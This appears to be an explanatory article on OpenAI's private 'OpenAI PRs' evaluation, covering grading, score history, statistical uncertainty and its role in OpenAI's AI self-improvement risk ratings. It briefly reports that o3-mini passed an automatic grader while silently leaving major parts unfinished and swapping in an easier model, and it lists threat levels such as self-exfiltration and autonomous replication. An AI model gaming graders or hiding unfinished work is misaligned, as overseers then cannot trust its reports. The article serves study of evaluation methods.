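# OpenAI PRs, the evaluation that asks AI models to reproduce OpenAI's internal code changes

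## What does the evaluation ask a model to do, and how is it graded?

OpenAI PRs is a private evaluation in which an AI model tries to reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees made to the company's software. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests the company's models for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, uses it to track if and when a model could automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer. OpenAI (2025) gave this reason when it first reported results, at the release of its o3-mini model. Research engineers write and maintain the code that an AI company uses to train and test its models, so a model that could do their job might help build its successors faster.

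Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI PRs comes from OpenAI's system cards, where the company reports a model's safety tests and results at release. The evaluation is part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks and tying safeguards to capability thresholds. At the start of 2025, the framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI PRs counted towards model autonomy. OpenAI first applied a second version of the framework to its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. In that version, the evaluation moved to a category called AI self-improvement, which covers models that could speed up or automate AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold in this category needs stronger safeguards.

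OpenAI PRs first appeared in the o3-mini card, dated 31 January 2025. The card for the o1 model, from December 2024, listed only four evaluations of model autonomy: questions from OpenAI's research-engineer interviews; SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems from open-source projects; some longer tasks, such as setting up a server; and MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions. The o3-mini card has the same four plus OpenAI PRs, which plausibly filled a gap. OpenAI had pointed out in the o1 card that interview questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. OpenAI PRs is the only one of the five evaluations that OpenAI's overview table classes as real-world machine-learning research.

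### One rollout, step by step

Programmers who share a codebase usually make changes on a separate copy, called a branch, and then open a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. A pull request records the code before and after the change. OpenAI builds its tasks from these records in its internal code repositories. For each task, people write both a prompt that describes the required change and the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as required.

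A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at one task, from the first instruction to the final code. It goes like this:

1. OpenAI sets a copy of the repository to its state before the employee's change and gives the model the prompt.
2. The model edits files in the codebase, using command-line tools and Python.
3. Once the model has finished, the hidden unit tests run on the modified code.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, known as the scaffold, gives it tools, passes on its commands and returns the results, so a score depends on both the model and the scaffold. For example, o3-mini scored 0%, and OpenAI suspected that the model was following instructions poorly and was confused about the format for calling tools. It often tried to use a command-line tool that did not exist instead of the Python tool provided, despite repeated examples and corrections.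 OpenAI warns that its results are probably lower bounds, since a better scaffold could raise them substantially.

A rollout succeeds only if every test specific to the task passes, so a change that passes nine tests out of ten scores the same as no change. The tests are hidden, which prevents the model from checking answers against them until one passes. OpenAI's interview coding questions come with their tests, so for those OpenAI reported the rate of success within 128 tries, reasoning that a model could check all its answers and submit one that works.

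OpenAI refers to "a hidden unit test" in one line and "all task-specific tests" in the next, so a task may have one test or many. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes two kinds of tests in that public benchmark. Some fail on the old code and pass on a correct fix, while regression tests pass both before and after the fix and so catch damage to unrelated functions. OpenAI does not state whether OpenAI PRs includes regression tests. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, the OpenAI PRs results for o3-mini and later models include a fix for incorrect grading on a minority of the dataset. OpenAI estimated that earlier models might gain 1 to 5 percentage points from the fix.

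### An invented example

OpenAI's written descriptions of the evaluation contain no actual task, so the one here is invented. It concerns the learning rate, a number that sets how far each step of training moves a model's internal values. Engineers often start it near zero and raise it over the first steps, which they call warm-up, because large early steps can throw training off course. The prompt might read:

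> Add learning-rate warm-up to the training script. Write a function `lr_at(step, base_lr, warmup_steps=0)`. The rate should rise linearly from 0 to `base_lr` over the first `warmup_steps` steps, then stay there. Runs that do not set `warmup_steps` must behave as they did before.

Two hidden tests check the result. The first looks at the rate halfway through warm-up and at its end, the second at a run without warm-up:

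```python
def test_rate_rises_in_a_straight_line():
    assert lr_at(50, 0.1, warmup_steps=100) == 0.05
    assert lr_at(100, 0.1, warmup_steps=100) == 0.1

def test_runs_without_warmup_are_unchanged():
    assert lr_at(0, 0.1) == 0.1
```

This solution passes both:

```python
def lr_at(step, base_lr, warmup_steps=0):
    if step < warmup_steps:
        return base_lr * step / warmup_steps
    return base_lr
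```

This one is shorter and nearly right:

```python
def lr_at(step, base_lr, warmup_steps=0):
    return base_lr * min(1, step / warmup_steps)
```

The shorter version handles warm-up correctly. It returns 0.05 at step 50 and 0.1 at step 100, so the first test passes. But if `warmup_steps` is left at its default of zero, the function divides by zero and crashes. The second test fails, so the whole rollout fails. A colleague reviewing the change would probably spot the fault and ask for one more line. The model gets no such feedback in the evaluation, and its attempt scores the same as one in which it never opened the file.

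The invented prompt gives the exact name of the function. Otherwise, a good solution that used another name would have failed both tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict because their authors wrote them to validate one specific change. Tests can also be too lenient. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Research Update* (2025) that none of an agent's changes in a hand-checked sample were ready to merge, although the agent often passed the tests.

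### From rollouts to a percentage

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. OpenAI's usual measure for coding tests of this kind is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt, which evaluators estimate by averaging several attempts per task. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of three tasks:

| Task | Successful attempts | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
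| A | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| B | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0% |

Pass@1 is the mean of the three pass rates, (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 42%. A looser measure, pass@4, would count a task as solved if any of its four attempts succeeded, giving 67% for the same twelve rollouts. OpenAI reports a measure of this kind, pass@12, for its hacking challenges.

According to the o3-mini card, OpenAI computes 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 with a bootstrap. It repeatedly redraws attempts at random from those it already has, recalculates the score each time, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. It treats the list of tasks as fixed. In the example, task A therefore always scores 100% and task C always scores 0%. Only task B's score varies, and the interval runs from 33% to 58%. If the three tasks were redrawn instead, the interval would run from 0% to 100%, because a different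 set of tasks could have produced almost any score. OpenAI acknowledges that its method can underestimate the uncertainty for very small datasets.

### Why the tasks are private and browsing is off

OpenAI turned off browsing when it ran OpenAI PRs on deep research, a model it built to search the web at length. It ran many of its other tests on the model both with and without browsing. OpenAI said the restriction was for security, to keep its internal codebase from leaking onto the internet. A browsing model sends requests to outside sites, and a search query about a function could presumably include some of its code. OpenAI also turned off browsing, for the same reason, when it tested o3 and o4-mini on OpenAI PRs.

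The ban on browsing protects the code and has little to do with cheating, which the privacy of the tasks already reduces. Evaluators call a test contaminated when a model can score well by retrieving the answers, either because it saw them in training or because it looks them up during the test. OpenAI described this risk in an online edition of the deep research card and named published solution pull requests as one thing a browsing model could find. SWE-bench Verified has this weakness because its problems come from public projects, and OpenAI said in the same card that it considered that benchmark contaminated. It called the OpenAI PRs tasks uncontaminated, saying that nobody can reach its internal codebase from the internet.

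Because the code is private, models should not encounter it in training data from the web, but OpenAI has the code and could in principle train a model on it. The company may well keep these repositories out of its training data, and the word "uncontaminated" implies that it does, but its descriptions of the evaluation do not mention a check. The privacy also prevents outside researchers from reading a task, rerunning a rollout or looking for a faulty test.

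### What OpenAI does not disclose

OpenAI describes the evaluation in almost the same words in its system cards for o3-mini, deep research, o3 and o4-mini, ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) and GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI, December 2025). The written entries in these five cards omit the same six details. OpenAI gives such details for other tests, sometimes a few paragraphs away. The table includes one test from OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

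| Not given for OpenAI PRs | What OpenAI gives for another test | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tasks | SWE-bench Verified: 477 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini card |
| Repositories | SWE-bench Verified: 12 open-source Python repositories | OpenAI, article on SWE-bench Verified |
| Age and size of the changes | OpenAI-Proof Q&A, on past faults in OpenAI's research code and training runs: each took a team over a day to solve | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking card |
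| Content of the "hints" | Cyber range, a simulated network attack: a rough plan for reaching the goal | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent card |
| Attempts per task | SWE-bench Verified: 4 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini card |
| Human baseline | ProtocolQA Open-Ended, on faulty laboratory procedures: 19 scientists with PhDs, median score 42% | OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex card |

According to every card, people wrote "the prompts, unit tests, and hints", but none of the three steps of a rollout involves a hint. The hints might be part of the prompt, an aid that OpenAI gives only in some runs, or left over from building the tasks. They could make a large difference. In the simulated network attacks, OpenAI found that hints helped o3 and o4-mini get significantly further, because they identified the relevant components and the rough order to deal with them in. If the hints in OpenAI PRs name the files to edit, the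 model skips part of an engineer's work.

The size of the changes also affects what a score means. A pull request can correct one line of a settings file or rebuild a large part of a training system, and a score of 40% would mean something different in each case. OpenAI could set a human baseline by giving the same prompts to engineers who had not seen the original changes. Their pass rate would help show how hard the tasks are and whether a score of 100% is possible, since a badly matched test can reject correct code.

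It is unclear what scaffold GPT-5.2-Codex ran in. The ChatGPT agent card says that "ChatGPT agent" modifies the files in the second step of a rollout, and the GPT-5.2-Codex card, published five months later, has the same phrase. The phrase is probably left over from copying, though it could also mean that OpenAI ran the newer model inside the older product's software.

By March 2026, OpenAI had stopped using the name OpenAI PRs. Its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking instead lists an evaluation called Monorepo-Bench, which has the same three steps, all-or-nothing rule and unexplained hints, and is set in "a large internal repository". OpenAI does not say in that card whether Monorepo-Bench includes any of the old tasks.

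## How have scores changed from one model to the next?

Scores on OpenAI PRs made one large jump, with deep research in February 2025, and seem to have changed little from then until July. OpenAI reported that deep research scored 30 points higher than o1 and 35 points higher than GPT-4.5, another model from that month. In April, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gave scores of 44% for o3 and 39% for o4-mini. In July, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent showed no improvement on the group of tests that includes OpenAI PRs.

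OpenAI publishes most of its results on this evaluation in bar charts and states only a few in text. The table includes only the scores and gaps that OpenAI stated in text from January to July 2025. It leaves out GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and later models.

| Model | Score, or gap to another model | Card | Test conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | No number in the text | OpenAI, deep research card, 25 February 2025 | Score copied from an earlier card; old grading |
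| o1 | 30 points below deep research | OpenAI, deep research card, 25 February 2025 | Score copied from an earlier card; old grading |
| o3-mini | 0% | OpenAI, o3-mini card, 31 January 2025 | Same score before and after safety training |
| Deep research | 30 points above o1 | OpenAI, deep research card, 25 February 2025 | After safety training; no browsing; corrected grading |
| GPT-4.5 | 35 points below deep research | OpenAI, GPT-4.5 card, February 2025 | Corrected grading |
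| o3 | 44% | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini card, April 2025 | Launch candidate; no browsing; corrected grading |
| o4-mini | 39% | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini card, April 2025 | Launch candidate; no browsing; corrected grading |
| ChatGPT agent | No number in the text | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent card, July 2025 | Browsing not mentioned; corrected grading |

A launch candidate is the version of a model that OpenAI intends to release. OpenAI does not name the scaffold (the software around the model) it used for any of these scores, so some of the differences between models could come from the scaffold.

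### Working out the missing levels

OpenAI wrote that deep research exceeded o1 "by 30%" and GPT-4.5 "by 35%". It seems to mean percentage points rather than relative differences. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI also described that model's 38% on SWE-bench Verified as 30% below deep research's 68%, which is correct only in percentage points.

The gaps put limits on the actual scores. GPT-4.5 can't have scored below zero, so deep research must have scored at least 35%. In April, OpenAI said that o3 had "the highest score on this evaluation at 44%". If that means the highest of any model so far, deep research scored 44% at most, and the rest follows by subtraction:

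| Model | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep research | 35% | 44% |
| o1 | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 9% |

o1 solved roughly one task in ten. This estimate assumes that deep research had the same score in both February system cards, and rounding could shift each limit by about a percentage point. The upper limits are less certain than the lower ones because OpenAI may have compared o3 only with the other models in its April chart.

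GPT-4o's score is less clear. OpenAI took its comparison scores for GPT-4o and o1 from "prior system cards", but OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) has no OpenAI PRs results, so the scores probably come from the o3-mini card, where OpenAI said that the o3-mini models had the lowest performance. GPT-4o therefore presumably scored above zero, but the text does not include its exact score.

### Why o3-mini scored zero

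The nonexistent tool that o3-mini kept calling was named bash, which is also the name of a common program for running typed commands. Because of those calls, the model's score is a poor guide to how well it could write code. A model that spends most of a rollout on failed calls may never produce a working change, and it then fails the hidden tests however well it can program. OpenAI added that the failed calls led to long conversations, which probably hurt o3-mini's performance further.

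OpenAI tested a research version of o3-mini trained to be helpful without refusing, as well as the safety-trained version. Both scored 0%, so refusals don't explain the result.

o3-mini did much better when run in other software. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 61% for o3-mini with an internal scaffold built for editing and debugging files, and 39% with an open-source scaffold called Agentless. The 61% came from a slightly different, non-final version of the model. o3-mini also had the highest success rate on several tasks in a terminal, where a simple program extracted Python commands from its answers and ran them. So it could write working code and use a Python tool in at least some settings.

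o3-mini's zero arguably still counts, because an engineer has to use the tools at hand, and a model that can't do so will not automate much engineering. But the Preparedness team wants to know what a model could do for someone who works around its weaknesses, and this one may have been easy to fix by giving o3-mini a real tool called bash, which OpenAI does not mention trying.

The rise from 0% in January to 44% in April therefore overstates the progress in coding. OpenAI said that o3 and o4-mini follow instructions and use tools better than o3-mini, and some of the 44 points must come from those improvements. o1 is a better starting point for the series, even though its score is uncertain.

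### The grading fix

The oldest models, GPT-4o and o1, are harder to compare with the rest because OpenAI did not rerun them after the grading fix. It copied their old scores into its new charts "for reference only" and estimated that they might gain 1 to 5 points.

Since OpenAI expects scores to go up, most of the old grading's errors must have been correct solutions marked as failures. Such errors lower a strong model's score by more points than a weak model's. Suppose that one task in ten had a test that no solution could pass, and that those tasks were otherwise typical. A model able to solve 10% of all tasks would lose 1 percentage point, while a model able to solve 50% would lose 5. OpenAI's estimate is for older and weaker models, so we can't use it to determine how much o3 would have lost under the old grading.

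If o1's score was between 5% and 14%, the correction would put it between 6% and 19%. Its gap to deep research would shrink from 30 points to between 25 and 29. Its apparent 5-point lead over GPT-4.5, which OpenAI tested after the correction, would grow to between 6 and 10. The bad grading accounts for only a small part of the February jump.

The correction's effect on o3-mini is less clear. OpenAI did not mention the correction in the January card that reported o3-mini's score of 0%. The explanation first appears in the deep research card, nearly four weeks later, and covers "o3-mini and later models". OpenAI had either already made the correction in January or regraded o3-mini afterwards. In April, OpenAI referred to o3-mini's "low performance" without repeating that figure, so the corrected score might be a little higher.

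In July 2025, OpenAI also revised its published results for another test, based on freelance programming jobs, after repairing that test. In the updated online edition of the o3 and o4-mini system card, the OpenAI PRs scores stayed at 44% for o3 and 39% for o4-mini.

### One jump, then a plateau

OpenAI built deep research on an early version of o3 that it had optimized for web browsing. The jump in February and the 44% in April therefore came largely from the same model, and counting them as two separate advances would be a mistake. If the limits above hold, the finished o3 scored at most 9 points higher than deep research.

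GPT-4.5 came out in the same month as deep research but scored 35 points lower, so whatever produced the jump was not common to all of OpenAI's new models. One plausible cause is training with tools. OpenAI trained deep research by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on tasks that required it to search, read files and run Python. A model trained on long chains of tool calls should be better at working through an unfamiliar codebase, even with browsing turned off.

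Better scaffolds may also have helped. At its release, o1 supported neither code execution nor file editing, which OpenAI gave as its reason for using Agentless on SWE-bench Verified. A rollout in OpenAI PRs needs both, so OpenAI must have connected o1 to an outside program. OpenAI used custom scaffolds for its Preparedness tests of deep research. It has not reported running the two models in the same scaffold, so it is unclear how much of the 25-to-30-point gap comes from scaffolding.

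After April, the scores appear to level off. ChatGPT agent combined deep research with the ability to operate websites, and OpenAI concluded that it did "not demonstrate improved performance" on software engineering and AI research tasks. That conclusion covers four tests together, so ChatGPT agent's score on OpenAI PRs could still have risen or fallen by a few points.

### Do small differences mean anything?

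o3 beat o4-mini by 5 points, and luck could have produced that lead. Results vary from one attempt to the next. OpenAI also had to pick some pull requests for the test and leave others out, and a different selection might have suited o4-mini better.

OpenAI's confidence intervals don't account for chance in which pull requests were selected, because its bootstrap resamples only the model's attempts at each task. If o3 scored 44% on 100 tasks, it could easily have scored 38% or 50% on another 100 pull requests from the same repositories.

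A standard formula gives the size of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Treat the tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar pull requests, with one attempt at each. If the score is *p* and the number of tasks is *n*, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool, is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 44% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points, in each direction.

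| Number of tasks | Margin around a score of 44% | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | ±14 points | 30% to 58% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 34% to 54% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 37% to 51% |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which row is closest. Several attempts per task would narrow the ranges somewhat by averaging out luck, but would not make the selection of tasks more representative. If o3 always solved the same 44 of 100 tasks and never the other 56, more attempts would not narrow the ranges at all.

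A comparison of two models on the same tasks is usually more precise than these margins suggest, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Only the tasks on which the models differ affect the gap. Suppose that there are 100 tasks, with these results:

| Result | Number of tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Both models succeed | 34 |
| Only o3 succeeds | 10 |
| Only o4-mini succeeds | 5 |
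| Both models fail | 51 |

o3 then scores 44% and o4-mini 39%, as they did in April. The margin on the 5-point gap is about ±7.5 points, compared with ±14 if each model had taken its own separate set of 100 tasks. That is a big improvement, but the interval still includes zero. Another way to see it is to toss a coin 15 times, once for each task on which the models differ. A split of 10 to 5 or worse, in either direction, comes up about 30% of the time. With the same pattern of disagreement, it would take around 230 tasks before a 5-point lead stood out from chance.

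I would therefore not read much into the order of o3 and o4-mini.

The February jump, by contrast, is larger than its likely margin of error. Even if deep research and o1 had been tested on separate sets of only 50 tasks, and had scored 40% and 10%, the margin on the 30-point gap would be about ±16 points.

OpenAI warns that scores near zero need extra care. Resampling a list of failures produces only failures, so o3-mini's confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. But a model that fails all of 100 randomly chosen tasks could plausibly have a true success rate of up to about 3%.

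### From OpenAI PRs to Monorepo-Bench

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2-Codex still included OpenAI PRs in December 2025. Three months later, OpenAI switched to Monorepo-Bench in its GPT-5.4 Thinking card, without giving a reason in the card's self-improvement section. In July 2025, by contrast, OpenAI explained that it had dropped its interview coding questions because models had saturated them, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

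A monorepo is a single repository that holds the code for many projects. Monorepo-Bench looks like a direct successor to OpenAI PRs, but the descriptions differ in a few places that might matter:

| | OpenAI PRs | Monorepo-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to reproduce | Pull requests by OpenAI employees | "Pull-request style contributions" |
| Code | "An OpenAI repository" for each task | One large internal repository |
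| What OpenAI says it tests | Real-world machine-learning research | Real-world software engineering and research engineering |

The phrase "pull-request style" doesn't make clear whether every task comes from a change an employee really made. The new label is also more modest. Much of the work in a company's main repository has little to do with research, so OpenAI may have chosen a more accurate description for the same kind of task. OpenAI also dropped the sentence about automating a research engineer's job that used to introduce OpenAI PRs.

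OpenAI gives the Monorepo-Bench scores in a chart and describes only one result in words, saying that GPT-5.4 Thinking performed "slightly higher than comparison models". If the test has around a hundred tasks, a slight lead could easily be chance. The result also can't be added to the series that began with GPT-4o, because the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. Scores on the two tests can only be compared through a model that took both.

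## What have the scores been used to claim about automating AI research?

OpenAI has mostly cited its tests of real research work, including OpenAI PRs, as evidence that its models can't yet automate AI research. It rated o3-mini, deep research and o3 below the High threshold, although their scores on OpenAI PRs ranged from 0% to 44%. No published score on the evaluation triggers a rating by itself.

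### From model autonomy to AI self-improvement

OpenAI was using a pull request as a yardstick before the evaluation existed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four levels of model autonomy and illustrated the High level with "an OpenAI pull request that trains a new model with highly diverse datasets". The new model would be better at editing codebases, and the model under test would have to build it with OpenAI's internal tools and documentation. The lowest level covered models that only take single steps on instruction. The other three were more demanding:

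| Level | What the model can do |
| --- | --- |
| Medium | Acquire resources through a chain of actions, such as setting up a rented server, or complete well-specified coding tasks in a standalone, toy or handcrafted repository |
| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive and replicate in the wild at a profit, copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite current security, or conduct AI research fully autonomously |

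A task in OpenAI PRs falls somewhere between Medium and High. The code comes from OpenAI's own repositories, as in the example for High, but the prompt describes the required change, so the task is not open-ended.

The line between Medium and High mattered because, under the first framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place. As a precaution, OpenAI gave o3-mini the same ratings with and without its safety training, so a High rating for autonomy would probably have blocked its launch.

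The second version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split model autonomy into three parts. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own thresholds and moved the other two, long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate, to a list of risks that need more research. It singled out self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse.

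A model now reaches High if its impact, compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can improve itself recursively, with AI research fully automated. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a measured speed-up, in which a model brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

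At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI requires stricter security controls. The framework does not list, for this category, the safeguards against misuse that OpenAI requires at High for biology and cybersecurity. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The newer High threshold concerns how much a model helps the people who use it. OpenAI PRs can't measure that directly, because the model works alone on a change that somebody has already described. A direct measurement would compare how much OpenAI's researchers get done with and without the model.

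### How a score becomes a rating

For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, scores that suggest a model may have reached the High or Critical level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for a deeper investigation, such as tests by outside experts. It considers all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation.

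A high score on OpenAI PRs would therefore not be enough to show that a model had reached one of the framework's thresholds, though it might prompt a closer look. Outsiders can't tell how high a score would prompt one, because the framework's sections on thresholds and measurement don't mention the evaluation, and OpenAI gave no indicative threshold alongside the scores for o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini.

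OpenAI has published such a number for at least one other test, TroubleshootingBench, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures. Its indicative threshold is 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with PhDs. In cybersecurity, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as having High capability because the model had met preset requirements linked to three tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model had this capability but could no longer rule it out.

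### The same verdict at 0% and at 44%

In January 2025, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model rated Medium for autonomy. OpenAI based the rating on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it has since abandoned. The model's score of 61% showed that it could competently do "well-specified coding tasks", which is also the wording of the Medium level. OpenAI did not rate it High because it performed poorly on tests of real machine-learning research.

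OpenAI PRs was the only autonomy test that OpenAI put under that label, so o3-mini's 0% was probably a large part of the case against rating the model High. That case is weak because the 0% may largely reflect the model's trouble with its tools.

Two other tests gave OpenAI better reasons for doubt. One was MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, in which a model normally had 24 hours for each competition. With ten attempts per competition, the earlier model o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them, and o3-mini was more than 10% behind.

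The second test was a set of longer tasks in a terminal. OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes satisfied the automatic grader, but staff who inspected the passing attempts found that it had left major parts unfinished without saying so. In several attempts at a task that called for a server running the language model Mistral 7B, it used an easier model instead. OpenAI did not count those tasks as passed.

None of these scores can rule out High on its own, because each is a lower bound and the model may be more capable than its score shows. OpenAI also has to argue that better tools or prompts wouldn't bring the model up to High. The second framework partly addresses this by calling for the best available scaffolds, the highest-capability settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, but it still treats the result as a lower bound.

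In February, OpenAI gave deep research the same Medium rating in almost the same words. It again cited SWE-bench Verified and repeated that the model "still performs poorly" on tests of real machine-learning research. But deep research had probably scored at least 35% on OpenAI PRs, whereas the earlier model had solved none of the tasks. OpenAI may have had other tests in mind the second time, or it may consider any score well below 100% poor.

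OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about o3 and o4-mini in April, this time under the new framework. OpenAI credited both models with competence at well-specified coding tasks but called such tasks "much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant". On more realistic or open-ended tests, it said, the models performed poorly, which suggested that they lacked the capabilities required for High. It did not name the tests it meant, but the scores narrow the possibilities:

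| Test | What it measures | o3 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview coding questions | Solving 18 short, self-contained problems like those in OpenAI's hiring interviews | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in open-source software | Up to 71% | No number in the text |
| SWE-Lancer | Doing programming jobs for which companies had paid freelancers | Up to 55% of the jobs that involve writing code | No number in the text |
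| OpenAI PRs | Reproducing code changes by OpenAI employees | 44% | 39% |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 published AI papers from scratch | 18% | 24% |

The 71% and 55% scores come from versions of o3 that OpenAI trained not to refuse, and the version that scored 55% could also browse the web. The scores for OpenAI PRs and PaperBench come from the launch candidates without browsing.

PaperBench is the strongest support for OpenAI's verdict. A model has to understand a paper's contribution, write the code and run the experiments, without being given a codebase or a description of the change to make. The grading is also more lenient than in OpenAI PRs. OpenAI divided the 20 papers into 8,316 small items that it can grade separately, so a model can earn points for a replication that doesn't work as a whole. o3's score of 18% would presumably be much lower under the all-or-nothing rule of OpenAI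 PRs.

Scores on the two tests also moved in opposite directions from o1 to o3. On PaperBench, o4-mini scored one point higher than o1, so o1 scored about 23%, roughly five points above o3. On OpenAI PRs, o3 solved at least twice as many tasks as o1, even after a generous allowance for the grading fix. PaperBench has only 20 papers, so the five-point drop could be chance. Still, its results give no evidence that whatever improved the scores on OpenAI PRs also made the models better at carrying a research project through from the beginning.

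o3's score of 44% on OpenAI PRs neither proved nor disproved that the model was below High. There is no human baseline, so it isn't clear that 44% is a poor result.

### A test of diagnosis

By March 2026, OpenAI was using three tests for this category: Monorepo-Bench, which had replaced OpenAI PRs; a version of MLE-bench cut to 30 competitions; and OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI concluded that the results allowed it to rule out High capability in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

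The GPT-5.4 card describes the High threshold as equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer", while the framework describes it as having the same impact as giving every researcher such an engineer as an assistant. A model could meet the framework's standard without meeting the card's. For example, it might be worse than an engineer at most of the job but very fast at the parts that take up most of a researcher's week. Researchers might then get as much extra work done as if each had hired an engineer.

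GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better than the comparison models on Monorepo-Bench and significantly better on MLE-bench. The OpenAI-Proof Q&A result therefore looks like the main reason for ruling out High, though OpenAI did not say how it weighed the three evaluations.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is named for its 20 problems, each of which took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. Each also delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. The model gets the code and the records of the run and has to find and explain the cause of problems such as an unexpected loss of performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug.

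OpenAI-Proof Q&A is close to the reverse of OpenAI PRs, where the prompt specifies the change and the model has to write the code. In the invented example about learning rates, the prompt asked for a warm-up period. A problem in the style of OpenAI-Proof Q&A would instead supply the logs of a training run that had gone wrong and ask for the cause. An engineer who could only write code for specified changes would need someone else to diagnose such problems.

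The highest score OpenAI reported was 8.33%, by GPT-5.2-Codex, so GPT-5.4 Thinking did no better. No whole number of problems out of 20 gives that percentage, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts. Five successes in 60 attempts, three per problem, would give this figure. With so few successes, small differences between models mean little, but all of them clearly failed most of the time.

That is decent evidence that the models couldn't replace OpenAI's research teams, but weaker evidence that they fell short of one mid-career engineer. Each problem had occupied a whole team, so a single engineer might fail most of them too, and OpenAI gave no human score for comparison.

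OpenAI has since reached a more serious conclusion in another category, cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and OpenAI confirmed that rating in September. A Critical rating for cybersecurity doesn't imply one for self-improvement, because OpenAI sets the thresholds separately. But OpenAI also cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as a reason to strengthen its safeguards throughout training.

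### The automated research intern

OpenAI had previously said what its models couldn't do, but in September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

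Even a perfect score on OpenAI PRs could not establish this claim. The sizes of the changes are unknown, so a model might pass every task without ever doing several days' worth of work. A pull request also records only the finished change, not any failed experiments before it. Monorepo-Bench has the same limits.

On its face, the claim also falls short of the High threshold. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and "well-defined" tasks are closer to OpenAI's 2023 Medium level than to the open-ended work it required for High that year.

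The intern appears to need a lot of supervision. Help Net Security (2026), a security news site, reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. OpenAI PRs is stricter in this respect because no human intervenes during a rollout, so a success rate from everyday use with human help can't be compared with pass@1.

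In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) disputed the idea of runaway progress and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results on one set of tasks don't refute the claim about an intern, since a system can reach a fixed standard and then stop improving. They are more of a problem for the 2028 target, which requires models to get much better at research than they are now.

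## Does passing the hidden tests show that a model can do the engineer's work?

A score on OpenAI PRs is too high if the hidden tests accept code that an engineer's colleagues would turn down, and too low if they reject code that does the job. Researchers have found both errors in public benchmarks built from pull requests. Even without these errors, the evaluation would cover only part of a research engineer's job, because the prompt already describes the change to make.

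### Tests that accept bad code

In August 2025, METR compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, in a basic scaffold, then ran the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. As in OpenAI PRs, the tests were hidden from the model.

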